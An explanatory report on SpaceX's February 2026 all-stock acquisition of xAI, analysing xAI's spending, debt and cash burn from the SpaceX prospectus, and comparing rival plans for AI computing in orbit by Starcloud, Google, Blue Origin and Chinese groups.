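# SpaceX's acquisition of xAI: the February 2026 merger, its reasons and its consequences

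## SpaceX, xAI and X before the merger

On 2 February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, the artificial-intelligence company that makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Elon Musk, who ran both companies, signed the memo announcing the deal on SpaceX's website. SpaceX paid in its own shares. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the value of SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, for a total of $1.25 trillion. Musk justified the acquisition by arguing that AI data centers need more electricity than can be supplied on the ground without hardship, and that SpaceX could put them in orbit, where sunlight is abundant. Mogensen noted in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* that the network might include as many as a million satellites, but that SpaceX had given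 few details of it. Fortune (2026) observed that Musk did not mention Grok.

All the businesses involved were private, so outsiders had to estimate their finances. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private markets, built its model of SpaceX from regulatory filings and other public disclosures. SpaceX provided much better figures a few months later, when it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public. They appear in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 3 June. A prospectus is partly a sales document, and this one uses many superlatives about SpaceX, so its accounts are more trustworthy than its descriptions of the company.

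### How a private company gets a price

A listed company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation usually rests on what investors paid when it last sold shares. For example, if a firm with 90 shares sells 10 new ones to a fund for $50, the fund has paid $5 a share. At that price all 100 shares come to $500, and newspapers report a "$500 valuation" although only $50 changed hands.

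SpaceX also hired an appraiser to value its shares so that it could price employees' stock options. The appraised value rose from $37 a share in May 2025 to $42.40 in October, adjusted for a later five-for-one share split. The two methods can give different values, and neither shows what the whole company would sell for.

In an all-stock merger, the buyer issues new shares to the target's owners instead of paying cash. If a buyer with 400 shares and its target agree that the buyer is worth four times as much, the buyer issues 100 new shares, and the target's owners get 100 of 500 shares, or a fifth of the combined company. They would get the same fifth if both valuations were doubled. For the shareholders of SpaceX and xAI, therefore, the ratio between the two valuations, also four to one, mattered more than the $1.25 trillion total.

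### SpaceX: Falcon, Starlink and Starship

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. The first stage of its main rocket, Falcon 9, lands after launch and flies again, which saves the cost of building a new one each time. In 2025 SpaceX launched 165 Falcon rockets and carried more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit worldwide. Of those launches, 43 were primarily for outside customers and 122 carried SpaceX's own satellites.

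Those satellites make up Starlink, which sells internet access from low orbit. It had about 9,600 of them in March 2026. Subscribers doubled in 2025, from 4.4 million to 8.9 million, while the average monthly payment fell from $91 to $81 as SpaceX expanded abroad and added cheaper plans. Airlines, shipping companies, mobile operators and governments also buy the service.

Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, was still in testing. SpaceX wants to reuse both of its stages and designed the current version to lift 100 metric tons, compared with about 13 tons on an average Falcon 9 mission. Starship first flew in 2023, and by January 2026 it had made 11 test flights without delivering a payload to orbit. The plan for data centers in space depends on Starship, and the program was behind schedule, as Mogensen pointed out.

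Understanding the accounts of SpaceX or xAI requires distinguishing revenue, capital expenditure, operating loss and cash burn. Suppose a small firm rents out AI chips. In its first year it receives $100 from customers, which is its revenue, and spends $80 on wages and electricity. It also spends $200 on chips that should last five years, which is capital expenditure. Accountants spread the cost of the chips over those five years as depreciation of $40 a year, so the firm has an operating loss of $20 (100 − 80 − 40). But it took in $100 and paid out $280, so its cash burn is $180, nine times its operating loss. A company that builds fast can therefore report a modest loss while using up far more cash.

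SpaceX reported the following 2025 results for its two older businesses, in billions of dollars. "Space" covers launches and spacecraft, and "Connectivity" is mostly Starlink.

| Segment | Revenue | Operating result | Result before depreciation, stock pay and one-off charges | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity | 11.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

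Starlink made the profit, while the Space segment lost money only because it bore $3.0 billion of research and development on Starship, most of which SpaceX expenses immediately. The segment's revenue also understates how often SpaceX launches, because the segment records no sale when a Falcon carries Starlink satellites. SpaceX instead includes the launch in the cost of the satellites in the Connectivity segment's accounts. Nearly three-quarters of Falcon launches in 2025 therefore added nothing to Space revenue.

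The last two columns show that the two segments together earned about $7.8 billion before depreciation in 2025 and spent about $8.0 billion on rockets, launch sites, satellites and ground equipment. This comparison is rough because it leaves out interest, taxes and the timing of payments, but it suggests that SpaceX could just about pay for its own building program that year and had no large surplus to fund another company's.

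By early 2026, outsiders had a fair idea of SpaceX's revenue. PitchBook estimated Starlink's 2025 revenue at $10.6 billion, about 67% of the company's total, which implies a total near $15.8 billion. The two segments took in $15.5 billion. PitchBook's estimate of Starlink's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, $5.8 billion, was further off. SpaceX's figure was $7.2 billion, though it covers a slightly wider business and excludes the cost of paying staff in stock.

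### xAI: Grok and the Colossus data centers

Musk and 11 researchers founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released its first Grok model that November. (xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October.) Grok is a family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write prose or computer code on request. xAI also offers tools that make images and video. People use Grok inside X or through its own app and website, and software developers pay to build it into their products. About 89 million people a month used Grok's AI features at the end of 2025. Roughly 0.9 million people subscribed to Grok itself, and another 4.1 million paid for premium versions of X.

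xAI stood out from other young AI companies for how quickly it built data centers. It set up the first, Colossus, in an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running there in 122 days. At Colossus II, which extends from Memphis across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, the first 110,000 chips of a newer type took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. That benchmark is for construction on an empty site, so the comparison overstates xAI's advantage for at least the first Colossus. xAI still built quickly, partly because it generated electricity on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

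Companies describe the size of facilities like these in watts, which measure the rate of energy use. They do so partly because "compute", the industry's word for the capacity to train and run AI models, has no simple unit. Chip counts are a poor measure because each generation of chips does more than the one before. Electricity is also often the scarcest resource. A company may have the money and the chips and still wait years for power.

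The first 100,000 chips at Colossus accounted for about 130 megawatts of power, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The 110,000 newer chips at Colossus II accounted for about 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each, roughly the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. At that rate, a gigawatt (a billion watts) runs about half a million chips.

According to SpaceX, xAI had 0.3 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2024 and 0.8 gigawatts a year later. SpaceX calculates these figures by multiplying the number of chips installed by the power each can draw. The calculation excludes cooling and other overheads, so the data centers need more electricity than the figures suggest. It also does not measure how much the chips were used, and a gigawatt of older chips may provide quite a different amount of computing from a gigawatt of newer ones. The unit is convenient for comparing data centers on the ground with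 those in orbit, because a satellite's solar panels also limit its capacity in watts.

### X, the former Twitter

SpaceX acquired X as part of xAI. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025. Like SpaceX's later purchase of xAI, this was an all-stock deal between two companies that Musk controlled. It valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting $12 billion of debt from X's total value of $45 billion.

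X was useful to an AI company for more than its advertising sales. It put Grok in front of a large audience. X and Grok together had about 520 million monthly users in December 2025. X also supplied Grok with fresh text. SpaceX counts about 350 million posts a day, including reposts, exchanges with Grok and material from automated accounts, and describes them as an advantage that rival models lack. The prospectus includes no test of Grok with and without these posts, so it is harder to tell how much they improve its answers.

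### Musk's position in each company

Musk had been SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman since May 2002. He had run xAI as chief executive since March 2023. At X he was chief technology officer and a director from the takeover in October 2022. After xAI bought X, he became president, treasurer and chief executive of the combined company. He owned shares in all of these companies.

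Musk's exact stakes just before the merger are less clear. The ownership table in SpaceX's prospectus shows holdings as of 1 May 2026, after the merger had converted his xAI stock into SpaceX stock. On that date he held about half of all SpaceX shares, counting options and shares he had yet to earn, and 85.1% of the votes. His share of the votes was larger because he held nearly all of the class B stock, which carries ten votes per share, while class A stock carries one.

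Musk gained some of that voting power three weeks before the merger. On 13 January 2026, SpaceX's board granted him a billion class B shares, again adjusted for the later split. He earns them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars, but he can vote them in the meantime. A further grant followed in March, so the May percentages cannot be applied directly to January.

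SpaceX's accounting gives firmer evidence of control. It treats both the 2025 purchase of X and the 2026 purchase of xAI as deals between companies under common control, meaning that the same person controlled both sides. SpaceX therefore restates its past results as though the businesses had always been one, which can make the group totals misleading on their own. They show an operating loss of $2.6 billion for 2025, but the Space and Connectivity segments together made an operating profit of $3.8 billion that year, and xAI and X account for the difference.

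SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press, in *Elon Musk Joins SpaceX and xAI Businesses Into a Single Company, Pre-IPO* (2026), reported that Musk was combining the companies before a "massive" offering planned for later in the year, and SiliconANGLE, in *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026), expected it to be among the largest in history. Buyers would have owned part of a rocket company with a very profitable internet service, but the merger added xAI, which was spending far more than it took in.

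## How xAI's spending outran its income, 2023 to January 2026

Investors and lenders paid for most of what xAI built. By the end of January 2026, the company had sold about $37.5 billion of new shares, excluding those held by X and SpaceX, and together with X it owed more than $22 billion. The two businesses had combined revenue of $8.8 billion from 2023 through 2025, and until 2025 nearly all of their revenue came from X.

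### The first share sales

xAI raised money by selling preferred stock in several series, each at its own price. Preferred shareholders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company closes or changes hands. They can also convert into ordinary shares, which they will want to do if the company has become much more valuable. SpaceX lists five series in the notes to its accounts. The amounts below leave out shares that X and SpaceX held.

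| Series | Sold in | Price per share | Amount raised, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| B | 2024 | $11.97 | $7.0 |
| C | 2024 | $21.65 | $6.0 |
| D | 2025 | $36.56 | $4.4 |
| E | 2025 and January 2026 | $75.46 | $19.4 |

BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia Capital and others invested in xAI's Series C round, which the company announced in December 2024. They paid almost 22 times the Series A price for a company with hardly any sales. They based that price on what Grok might earn later and how quickly xAI had built Colossus.

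### The merger with X

X already owned a quarter of xAI's Series A shares when the two companies merged in March 2025. The merger put them under a new holding company, which issued 2.776 of its shares for each X share and one for each xAI share. At the announced values of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X, X's owners were due about 29% of the combined company (33 ÷ 113).

The $12 billion of debt subtracted in valuing X came mostly from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. SpaceX's restated accounts show $1.6 billion of interest for 2024, nearly all of it on X's loans. X and xAI together earned $0.35 billion that year before depreciation, stock pay and one-off charges, too little to cover the interest. X's advertising revenue also fell by $595 million in 2024 as advertisers left.

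X's owners exchanged shares in an indebted advertising business for shares in xAI, which investors were eager to fund. xAI's owners got X's revenue, audience and stream of posts, along with a subsidiary that owed about $12.5 billion. X's lenders kept their claim on X's own assets. Less than a year later, SpaceX's shareholders similarly took on xAI's business and debts in a larger deal.

### Borrowing in 2025

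X borrowed $4.7 billion in February 2025 and $1.2 billion in April, at a fixed 9.5%, to repay short-term loans from the Twitter purchase. This gave X more time to pay off its debt but almost no new cash.

xAI itself borrowed $5 billion in June, due in 2030. It sold $3 billion of notes paying 12.5% a year and took a $1 billion loan at the same rate. A second $1 billion loan carried a floating rate, 7.25 percentage points above a benchmark for US dollar loans. SpaceX had a credit line, which it had not used, at 0.75 to 1.25 points above the same benchmark. The gap of at least six points comes to $60 million a year on every billion dollars borrowed.

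In the autumn an xAI subsidiary raised cash by selling AI hardware to the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and renting it back over the following years. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. Accounting rules did not allow SpaceX to treat the deal as a sale, because the terms were too much like a loan secured on the hardware. The group's accounts therefore still list the hardware as an asset and show a debt of $4.5 billion. A second lease with Valor, signed in January 2026 and amended after SpaceX bought xAI, added $5.4 billion.

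At the end of 2025 X and xAI owed about $22 billion between them. SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses had almost no debt.

### The $20 billion round

In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and news reports put its value at about $230 billion. The share price was a little more than twice the Series D price. The reported value is plausible because SpaceX acquired roughly 3.1 billion xAI shares a few weeks later, which come to about $236 billion at $75.46 each.

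SpaceX's accounts show that xAI had already sold $13.5 billion of Series E shares by 31 December 2025. It sold another $5.9 billion before the merger. Tesla had also agreed to invest $2 billion, but did not receive its shares until March, by which time they were SpaceX shares. Adding the full $20 billion from the Series E to xAI's year-end cash would therefore overstate its resources at the time of the merger.

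### What the accounts later showed

Outsiders could see xAI's share sales and some of its loans, but not the financial results of the business they funded. SpaceX published those results in its prospectus, as its AI segment. The segment includes X for all three years, although xAI bought X only in 2025, and SpaceX does not report the two separately. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
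|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.96 | 2.62 | 3.20 |
| Research and development | 0.19 | 1.18 | 5.06 |
| Operating result | −3.97 | −1.56 | −6.36 |
| Segment Adjusted EBITDA | 1.22 | 0.35 | −1.24 |
| Capital expenditure | 0.46 | 5.63 | 12.73 |

The AI segment's operating loss in 2025 was $6.36 billion, about twice its revenue of $3.2 billion. Some web pages mistakenly list the revenue figure as the loss.

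The business deteriorated from 2023 to 2024, although its reported operating results were worse in 2023. The 2023 results included a $3.8 billion non-cash write-down of the Twitter brand, which the company took when it renamed the platform X. Without the write-down, the 2023 loss would have been about $0.2 billion.

Segment Adjusted EBITDA is SpaceX's name for the operating result before depreciation, amortization (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as brands and customer lists), stock-based pay, restructuring charges and write-downs. Companies like such measures because they look better than the operating result, and this one leaves out real costs. It is useful here because most of those costs did not use cash that year.

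### How much cash xAI used

The day after the merger, eWeek's *Elon Musk Aims for Orbital Data Centers After Record-Setting Merger* (2026) described xAI as "reportedly burning $1 billion a month". Readers can check this figure against the prospectus.

Segment Adjusted EBITDA for 2025 was minus $1.24 billion, which is roughly how much the segment's day-to-day operating costs exceeded its revenue. Capital expenditure was another $12.73 billion, bringing the combined shortfall to about $13.96 billion, or $1.16 billion a month.

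The operating loss already includes $3.57 billion of depreciation and amortization, so adding capital expenditure to it, which gives $19.1 billion, overstates the cash the companies used. Part of the $3.57 billion is the cost of chips bought in 2025, which capital expenditure counts in full. The rest relates to things the companies paid for in earlier years. The chip-rental firm in the previous section had an operating loss of $20 and spent $200 on chips. Those add up to $220, but the firm used only $180 because $40 of its costs was depreciation on those chips.

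The operating loss also includes $1.06 billion of stock pay, which reduced shareholders' stakes but used no cash, and $0.49 billion of restructuring charges, only some of which the company paid that year. Excluding all three items from the $6.36 billion loss leaves the $1.24 billion used above.

The estimate of $13.96 billion leaves out interest and severance costs. The whole group paid $1.5 billion of interest in cash in 2025, nearly all of it on the debts of X and xAI. X also paid $0.2 billion in severance and related costs. Adding these brings the total to about $15.7 billion, or $1.3 billion a month. The true figure may be higher or lower, depending on when customers paid their bills and when suppliers received their money.

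So the reported $1 billion a month was roughly right but a little low. It may well have been accurate when first calculated, because spending rose during the year. Excluding interest, the segment used about $0.9 billion a month in the first quarter of 2025 and averaged $1.25 billion a month over the remaining three quarters.

At the end of 2025 the whole group also owed suppliers $7.1 billion for property and equipment it had already received, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. SpaceX does not divide this sum among its segments, but the AI segment accounted for 61% of the group's capital expenditure, so a large part of the amount owed was probably xAI's.

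### Where the money went

Most of the money went into data centers. The AI segment's capital expenditure in 2025 was four times its revenue and more than one and a half times what SpaceX spent on rockets, launch sites and Starlink combined. SpaceX does not disclose how much went to chips and how much to buildings or power equipment.

SpaceX depreciates servers over five or six years and data center infrastructure over 20 to 25, so the cost of chips affects its operating result gradually. A billion dollars of servers adds at most about $200 million to costs in each year of use. The losses from the 2025 purchases will therefore continue to the end of the decade unless revenue catches up.

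The segment's research and development spending, mainly the cost of training Grok, rose by $3.9 billion in 2025. Depreciation of chips accounted for $1.7 billion of the increase. Cloud computing and data center running costs added $1.4 billion, which means xAI was still renting computing capacity while it built its own. Staff and overheads made up the remaining $0.8 billion.

Pay rose outside research too, and legal expenses grew by $189 million. Stock-based pay across the segment rose from $16 million in 2024 to $1.06 billion in 2025. The $487 million restructuring charge came mainly from settlements with former Twitter employees over the job cuts that began in 2022.

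xAI did not buy all of its power supply outright. In April 2025 it put $86 million into a joint venture with a subsidiary of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a company that supplies power equipment. The venture was to own generators and rent them to xAI's data center. This kept the price of the generators out of xAI's capital expenditure, but committed it to paying rent later. It had paid none by the end of 2025.

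Revenue grew far less than spending, rising by $581 million in 2025. Subscriptions to X and Grok accounted for $365 million of the increase. Advertising revenue rose by $116 million, a fifth of its decline the year before, and licensing data to other companies added $88 million.

### Was the merger a rescue?

Two days after the merger, Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX, which had few credible competitors, with xAI, which had billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue. The prospectus supports much of this. Interest on the group's debt, nearly all of which was owed by X and xAI, came to $1.8 billion in 2025, more than half of the AI segment's revenue. The segment was losing money even before interest.

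Bloomberg Law's claim that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses fits the later accounts less well. The $3.2 billion in the prospectus excludes sales between SpaceX, xAI and X, and SpaceX describes its dealings with Tesla as immaterial, apart from some large purchases. So outside customers must have supplied almost all of that revenue. The claim may still be true of the income xAI recorded before SpaceX removed the internal sales.

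SpaceX's ability to borrow and sell shares was more useful to xAI than Starlink's profits. The simplest version of the rescue theory, in which those profits were to pay for Grok, does not really fit the figures. SpaceX's two older segments spent about as much on their own equipment in 2025 as they earned, which left far less than the $14 billion that the AI segment used. But banks lent to SpaceX at far lower rates than to xAI, and it was about to sell stock to the public. A month after the merger, SpaceX took out a cheaper loan and repaid most of X's and xAI's debts. In June it named AI computing infrastructure among the main uses for the money from its share sale.

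Even so, investors were still willing to fund xAI, which had just sold $19.4 billion of stock at twice the price of the previous series. Its lenders were not pressing it either, as less than $2.5 billion of the group's debt was due before 2029. SpaceX also estimated that the fixed-rate loans and notes of X and xAI were worth 4% to 6% more than the amounts owed at the end of 2025. Debt is usually worth less than its face value when lenders doubt they will be repaid. SpaceX's estimates are not prices from actual trades, but they suggest that xAI was not close to default.

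The price SpaceX paid also suggests that xAI was not failing. xAI employees could take cash instead of SpaceX stock at $75.46 a share, the Series E price, whereas the buyer of a failing company can usually insist on a discount. But this is weaker evidence, because Musk controlled both companies and no independent buyer tested the price.

In the memo that eWeek quoted, Musk explained the merger by saying that AI needed data centers in orbit and SpaceX could launch them. This is a good reason for the two companies to work together. It explains less well why they had to merge, since xAI could have bought launches as a customer, or why they did so in February 2026, when Starship had yet to deliver a payload to orbit. Musk's strategic reason is also compatible with the financial one, because a company planning to put data centers in space would need even more capital than one building them in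 Memphis.

A rough estimate of xAI's reserves helps show how urgently it needed money. In 2025 X and xAI raised about $17.9 billion by selling shares and $9 billion by borrowing, after repayments, and used about $15.7 billion. Allowing for smaller items such as share buybacks, they probably ended the year with about $10 billion more than they started with. The last part of Series E brought in another $5.9 billion. Together, these sums were enough for about a year at the 2025 rate of spending.

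xAI did not intend to keep to the 2025 rate. At the end of December it bought a third building in the Memphis area, with plans to raise its capacity from 0.8 gigawatts to nearly 2. The AI segment's capital expenditure from 2023 to 2025 came to $18.8 billion, or roughly $24 billion for each gigawatt in place. By that measure the expansion would cost around $28 billion. The measure is crude, because some of the past spending was for equipment that was not yet running and some of it was for X, but even a much lower figure would have exceeded xAI's reserves. In the first quarter of 2026, mostly under SpaceX's ownership, the segment used about $2.8 billion a month.

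The evidence is consistent with xAI being able to continue alone through most of 2026, but only by slowing its construction or raising another very large sum from investors within months. The merger gave it a cheaper source of money before it had to test whether investors would provide that sum. "Rescue" is therefore too strong a word if it means that xAI was about to run out of money or default.

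## Other organizations' plans for AI computing in orbit, 2024 to 2026

Several organizations were working on AI data centers in orbit before SpaceX bought xAI. Starcloud, an American startup then called Lumen Orbit, set out the idea in a white paper in 2024. According to van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), the company expected cheap solar power, lower cooling costs because satellites can radiate their heat into space, and almost unlimited room to expand.

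Some of these projects had satellites in orbit by the time of the merger. In May 2025 the Chinese company Adaspace launched the first 12 satellites of a planned network of 2,800. Musk publicly described his own version of the idea that October. In November Google announced its project, Suncatcher, and Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia AI chip.

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite constellations in the United States, for permission to launch up to a million satellites. Two American rivals, Starcloud and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, followed in March with applications for tens of thousands each. At the time of the merger, SpaceX trailed Starcloud and Adaspace in flying computing hardware.

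### Starcloud

Starcloud's satellite carried an Nvidia H100, the type of chip that xAI had installed by the hundred thousand at Colossus. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*, the chip provided 100 times more computing power than had ever operated in space. In December 2025 Starcloud used it to train a language model and to run Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download.

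In training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Answering a request with the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. Developers of the largest models spread the training over hundreds of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange data. A satellite with one chip cannot test whether that would work in orbit.

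Starcloud showed that a commercial data-center chip can survive a launch and do both jobs in space. The Next Web gives no figures for the size of the trained model, the speed of the chip or the number of errors, so it is hard to tell how well the chip worked.

In March 2026 Starcloud asked the FCC to approve a constellation of up to 88,000 satellites. Marcy's *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists this among several such proposals. Starcloud raised $170 million that month or shortly before, at a valuation of $1.1 billion. In August it raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, as Jewett reported in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026).

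Nvidia joined Starcloud's August funding round, according to *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026). It has also announced Vera Rubin Space-1, a chip system for orbital data centers. Nvidia's involvement is a sign of interest from a company that knows the hardware well, though Nvidia is also investing in a customer for its own chips.

In the spring, The Next Web reported that Starcloud was planning to launch a 200-kilowatt satellite in October 2026, but it is unclear whether the company did so. The power figure deserves some caution, because the whole electrical system of the International Space Station produces about the same amount. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip of the first Colossus installation, 200 kilowatts would be enough for about 150 H100s, up from one.

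A spacecraft built by Firefly, another American space company, is due to carry a Starcloud prototype to lunar orbit in 2028, as Boyle reported in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (2026). A radio signal takes more than a second to travel between the Moon and the Earth, so the mission is probably more relevant to processing data from other spacecraft than to answering questions from people on the ground.

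### Google's Suncatcher

Google's Suncatcher design has groups of 81 satellites, each group with a radius of about a kilometer. Every satellite would carry tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers, and exchange data with its neighbors by laser. Flying close together makes these links much faster, which would let each group work more like a single computer. The satellites would follow a sun-synchronous orbit along the boundary between day and night, where they would have sunlight almost all the time.

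Google and the satellite company Planet Labs originally planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, but they flew a single prototype first. It launched on 1 October 2026 aboard Transporter-18, a SpaceX mission shared by several customers. Beals, a senior director at Google, announced the launch in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs.

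After three weeks of checks, Google's engineers sent the satellite a prompt as it passed over a ground station, asking for a haiku about being in space. Gemma 4, a newer version of Gemma, wrote one, and the satellite sent it down while flying over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's systems, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*.

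In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026), Beals called the haiku the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The record is narrow because TPUs are Google's own chips. Starcloud had run another version of Gemma on its Nvidia chip ten months earlier.

The prototype can do very little computing. It generates at most one kilowatt and can run only one of its four chips at a time. Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, says a run can last about 20 minutes and attributes the limit to power. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*, cites NPR for a limit of 15 minutes, after which the chips have to cool down.

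Both explanations may be right. A Google employee wrote that Gemma had run on stored solar energy, which suggests that a chip drains the satellite's batteries while it works. The satellite also has no air or water around it, so it relies on heat pipes and radiators to carry heat away. Short runs also make communication harder, because the engineers have to fit them around the satellite's passes over ground stations.

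Google built the prototype to test how TPUs cope with launch vibration, extreme temperatures and radiation, which can change data in a chip's memory without warning. It expects the experiments to take about a year. Earlier ground tests suggested that radiation would cause fewer problems for inference than for training.

If the chips keep working, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027. They will generate more power and test the laser links. Those links are central to Suncatcher, and the single prototype cannot test them.

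### Blue Origin and the Chinese projects

Blue Origin's Project Sunrise is a proposal for 51,600 satellites. In October 2026, seven months after the company applied to the FCC, Quiroz-Gutierrez still described it as a proposal. It is unclear which chips the satellites would carry or when the first would fly. Blue Origin has an advantage over Starcloud and Google because it builds its own large rocket.

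Blue Origin may fully intend to build Project Sunrise, but its application is weaker evidence of that than a satellite in orbit would be. Applying costs far less than building the network, and a company may want to keep its options open while rivals seek permission for their own networks. SpaceX warned investors that other companies had obtained rights to radio frequencies to keep competitors out of a market.

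Adaspace, by contrast, has satellites in orbit, but fewer details about them are public in English. Marcy cites a May 2025 report in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics that calls Adaspace's first 12 spacecraft "AI-cloud satellites". Marcy does not describe their chips or what they have computed, and it is unclear how many of the remaining 2,788 have been launched.

China's main state-owned space contractor, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), has a five-year plan for data centers in space. Space.com reported the plan on 5 February 2026, three days after SpaceX announced the merger.

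Published research from China suggests that some of this work has more modest aims than replacing AI data centers on the ground. Van Berkel found that the few figures in a Tsinghua University design for a computing network in space were orders of magnitude below what an AI data center needs. Researchers in Hangzhou, in an overview that van Berkel also discusses, described cooperative computing between satellites as at an early stage. But these academic papers may not reflect what Adaspace or CASC is building.

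### Plans compared with launches

The table shows each organization's plans and the launches that are publicly known.

| Organization | Satellites planned | AI chips | Known launches | Next step with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 | Nvidia | 1, in November 2025 | Prototype in lunar orbit, 2028 |
| Google | Groups of 81 | Google TPUs | 1, in October 2026 | Two linked satellites, 2027 |
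| Blue Origin | 51,600 | Unclear | None known | Unclear |
| Adaspace | 2,800 | Unclear | 12, in May 2025 | Unclear |
| CASC | Unclear | Unclear | None known | End of five-year plan, around 2030 |

Starcloud, Blue Origin and Adaspace plan up to 142,400 satellites between them. They are known to have launched 13, fewer than one in 10,000 of the planned total. Blue Origin's constellation alone would be more than five times the size of Starlink in March 2026.

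The amount of computing depends on the power of each satellite as well as the number of satellites. If Starcloud launched 88,000 satellites with the same power as Google's prototype, they would generate 88 megawatts in total, less than the first 100,000 chips at Colossus required. Van Berkel's cost study assumes satellites of about 100 kilowatts each. At that power, 88,000 satellites would generate 8.8 gigawatts, 11 times xAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

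Marcy, an astronomer, calculates that a 5-gigawatt data center in orbit would need about 15 square kilometers of solar panels, a square nearly 4 kilometers on each side. Nobody has built anything close to that size in space. Divided among 88,000 satellites, the same area comes to about 170 square meters each, compared with about 105 on a current Starlink satellite. The individual satellites could therefore be fairly ordinary in size, and the main difficulty would be building and launching so many of them and getting them to work together.

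### SpaceX's claim that nobody had tried it

Starcloud ran one language model in orbit and trained another there six months before SpaceX warned investors, in its June 2026 prospectus, that neither it nor anyone else had "operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute". Adaspace's 12 satellites had been in orbit for a year by then, but they are weaker evidence against SpaceX's claim because their work is less well documented. In April 2026, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley wrote in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* that organizations were proposing orbital data centers and even testing them at small scale.

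Taken literally, then, SpaceX's statement was false. The word "attempted" also makes it hard for SpaceX to argue that a single chip is not a data center and that it meant computing on a commercially useful scale. Nobody had operated anything on that scale, but Starcloud had flown a test satellite, raised $170 million and applied to launch 88,000 more satellites.

SpaceX also knew about Starcloud. The same prospectus lists, among its sources of market and industry data, an article on data centers in space by Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, which the World Economic Forum published in January 2026.

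The statement appears in a list of risks, where companies have a legal reason to make their warnings broad. By ignoring Starcloud's tests, SpaceX made its own plan look more uncertain, so an investor who believed the statement would have been too cautious about the technology. The same investor might also have underestimated SpaceX's competition.

SpaceX added that nobody had tested how conditions in space affect this kind of equipment. That is also untrue as written, but closer to the truth. Operators typically design low-orbit satellites to last about five years, but Starcloud's results came within weeks of launch, so they could not show how many chips would still work after several years of radiation and temperature changes. Google's prototype, which should provide about a year of evidence, launched four months after SpaceX filed this version of the prospectus.

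### What the rivals' interest is worth as evidence

The rival projects are some evidence that Musk did not invent orbital computing to justify the merger. Google, which has its own AI models, chips and data centers, began work on the idea independently. Investors paid twice as much for Starcloud's shares in August as in March.

The sums are still small by the standards of the AI industry. Starcloud's two fundraisings in 2026 came to $420 million. SpaceX's AI segment spent that much on equipment and buildings every 12 days in 2025, all of it for use on the ground. Startup investors can also make money by backing projects with only a modest chance of success if the reward would be large enough, so their investment does not mean they think a project will probably work.

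Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said in November 2026 that an orbital data center might cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. The Information's *Google Energy Chief* quotes her as wanting to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial". Rahmoune (2026), in *Data centers dans l'espace*, reported that Google thinks SpaceX's Starship would have to fly 1,800 times before orbital data centers became viable. It can still be sensible for Google to pay for a prototype, because a small test is a cheap way to prepare for a technology that may be useful in ten years.

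The rivals' near-term plans also focus on inference. Starcloud raised its latest funding to run models in orbit, and Google aims to run large inference workloads there, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026). These plans fit van Berkel's conclusion that inference in low orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete with training them on the ground. Gaalema and colleagues also expect inference to come first, because many requests can tolerate a delay, while chips training a model together must stay closely synchronized. If they are right, orbital data centers could handle some of Grok's requests, but xAI would still need large sites such as Colossus to train new versions.

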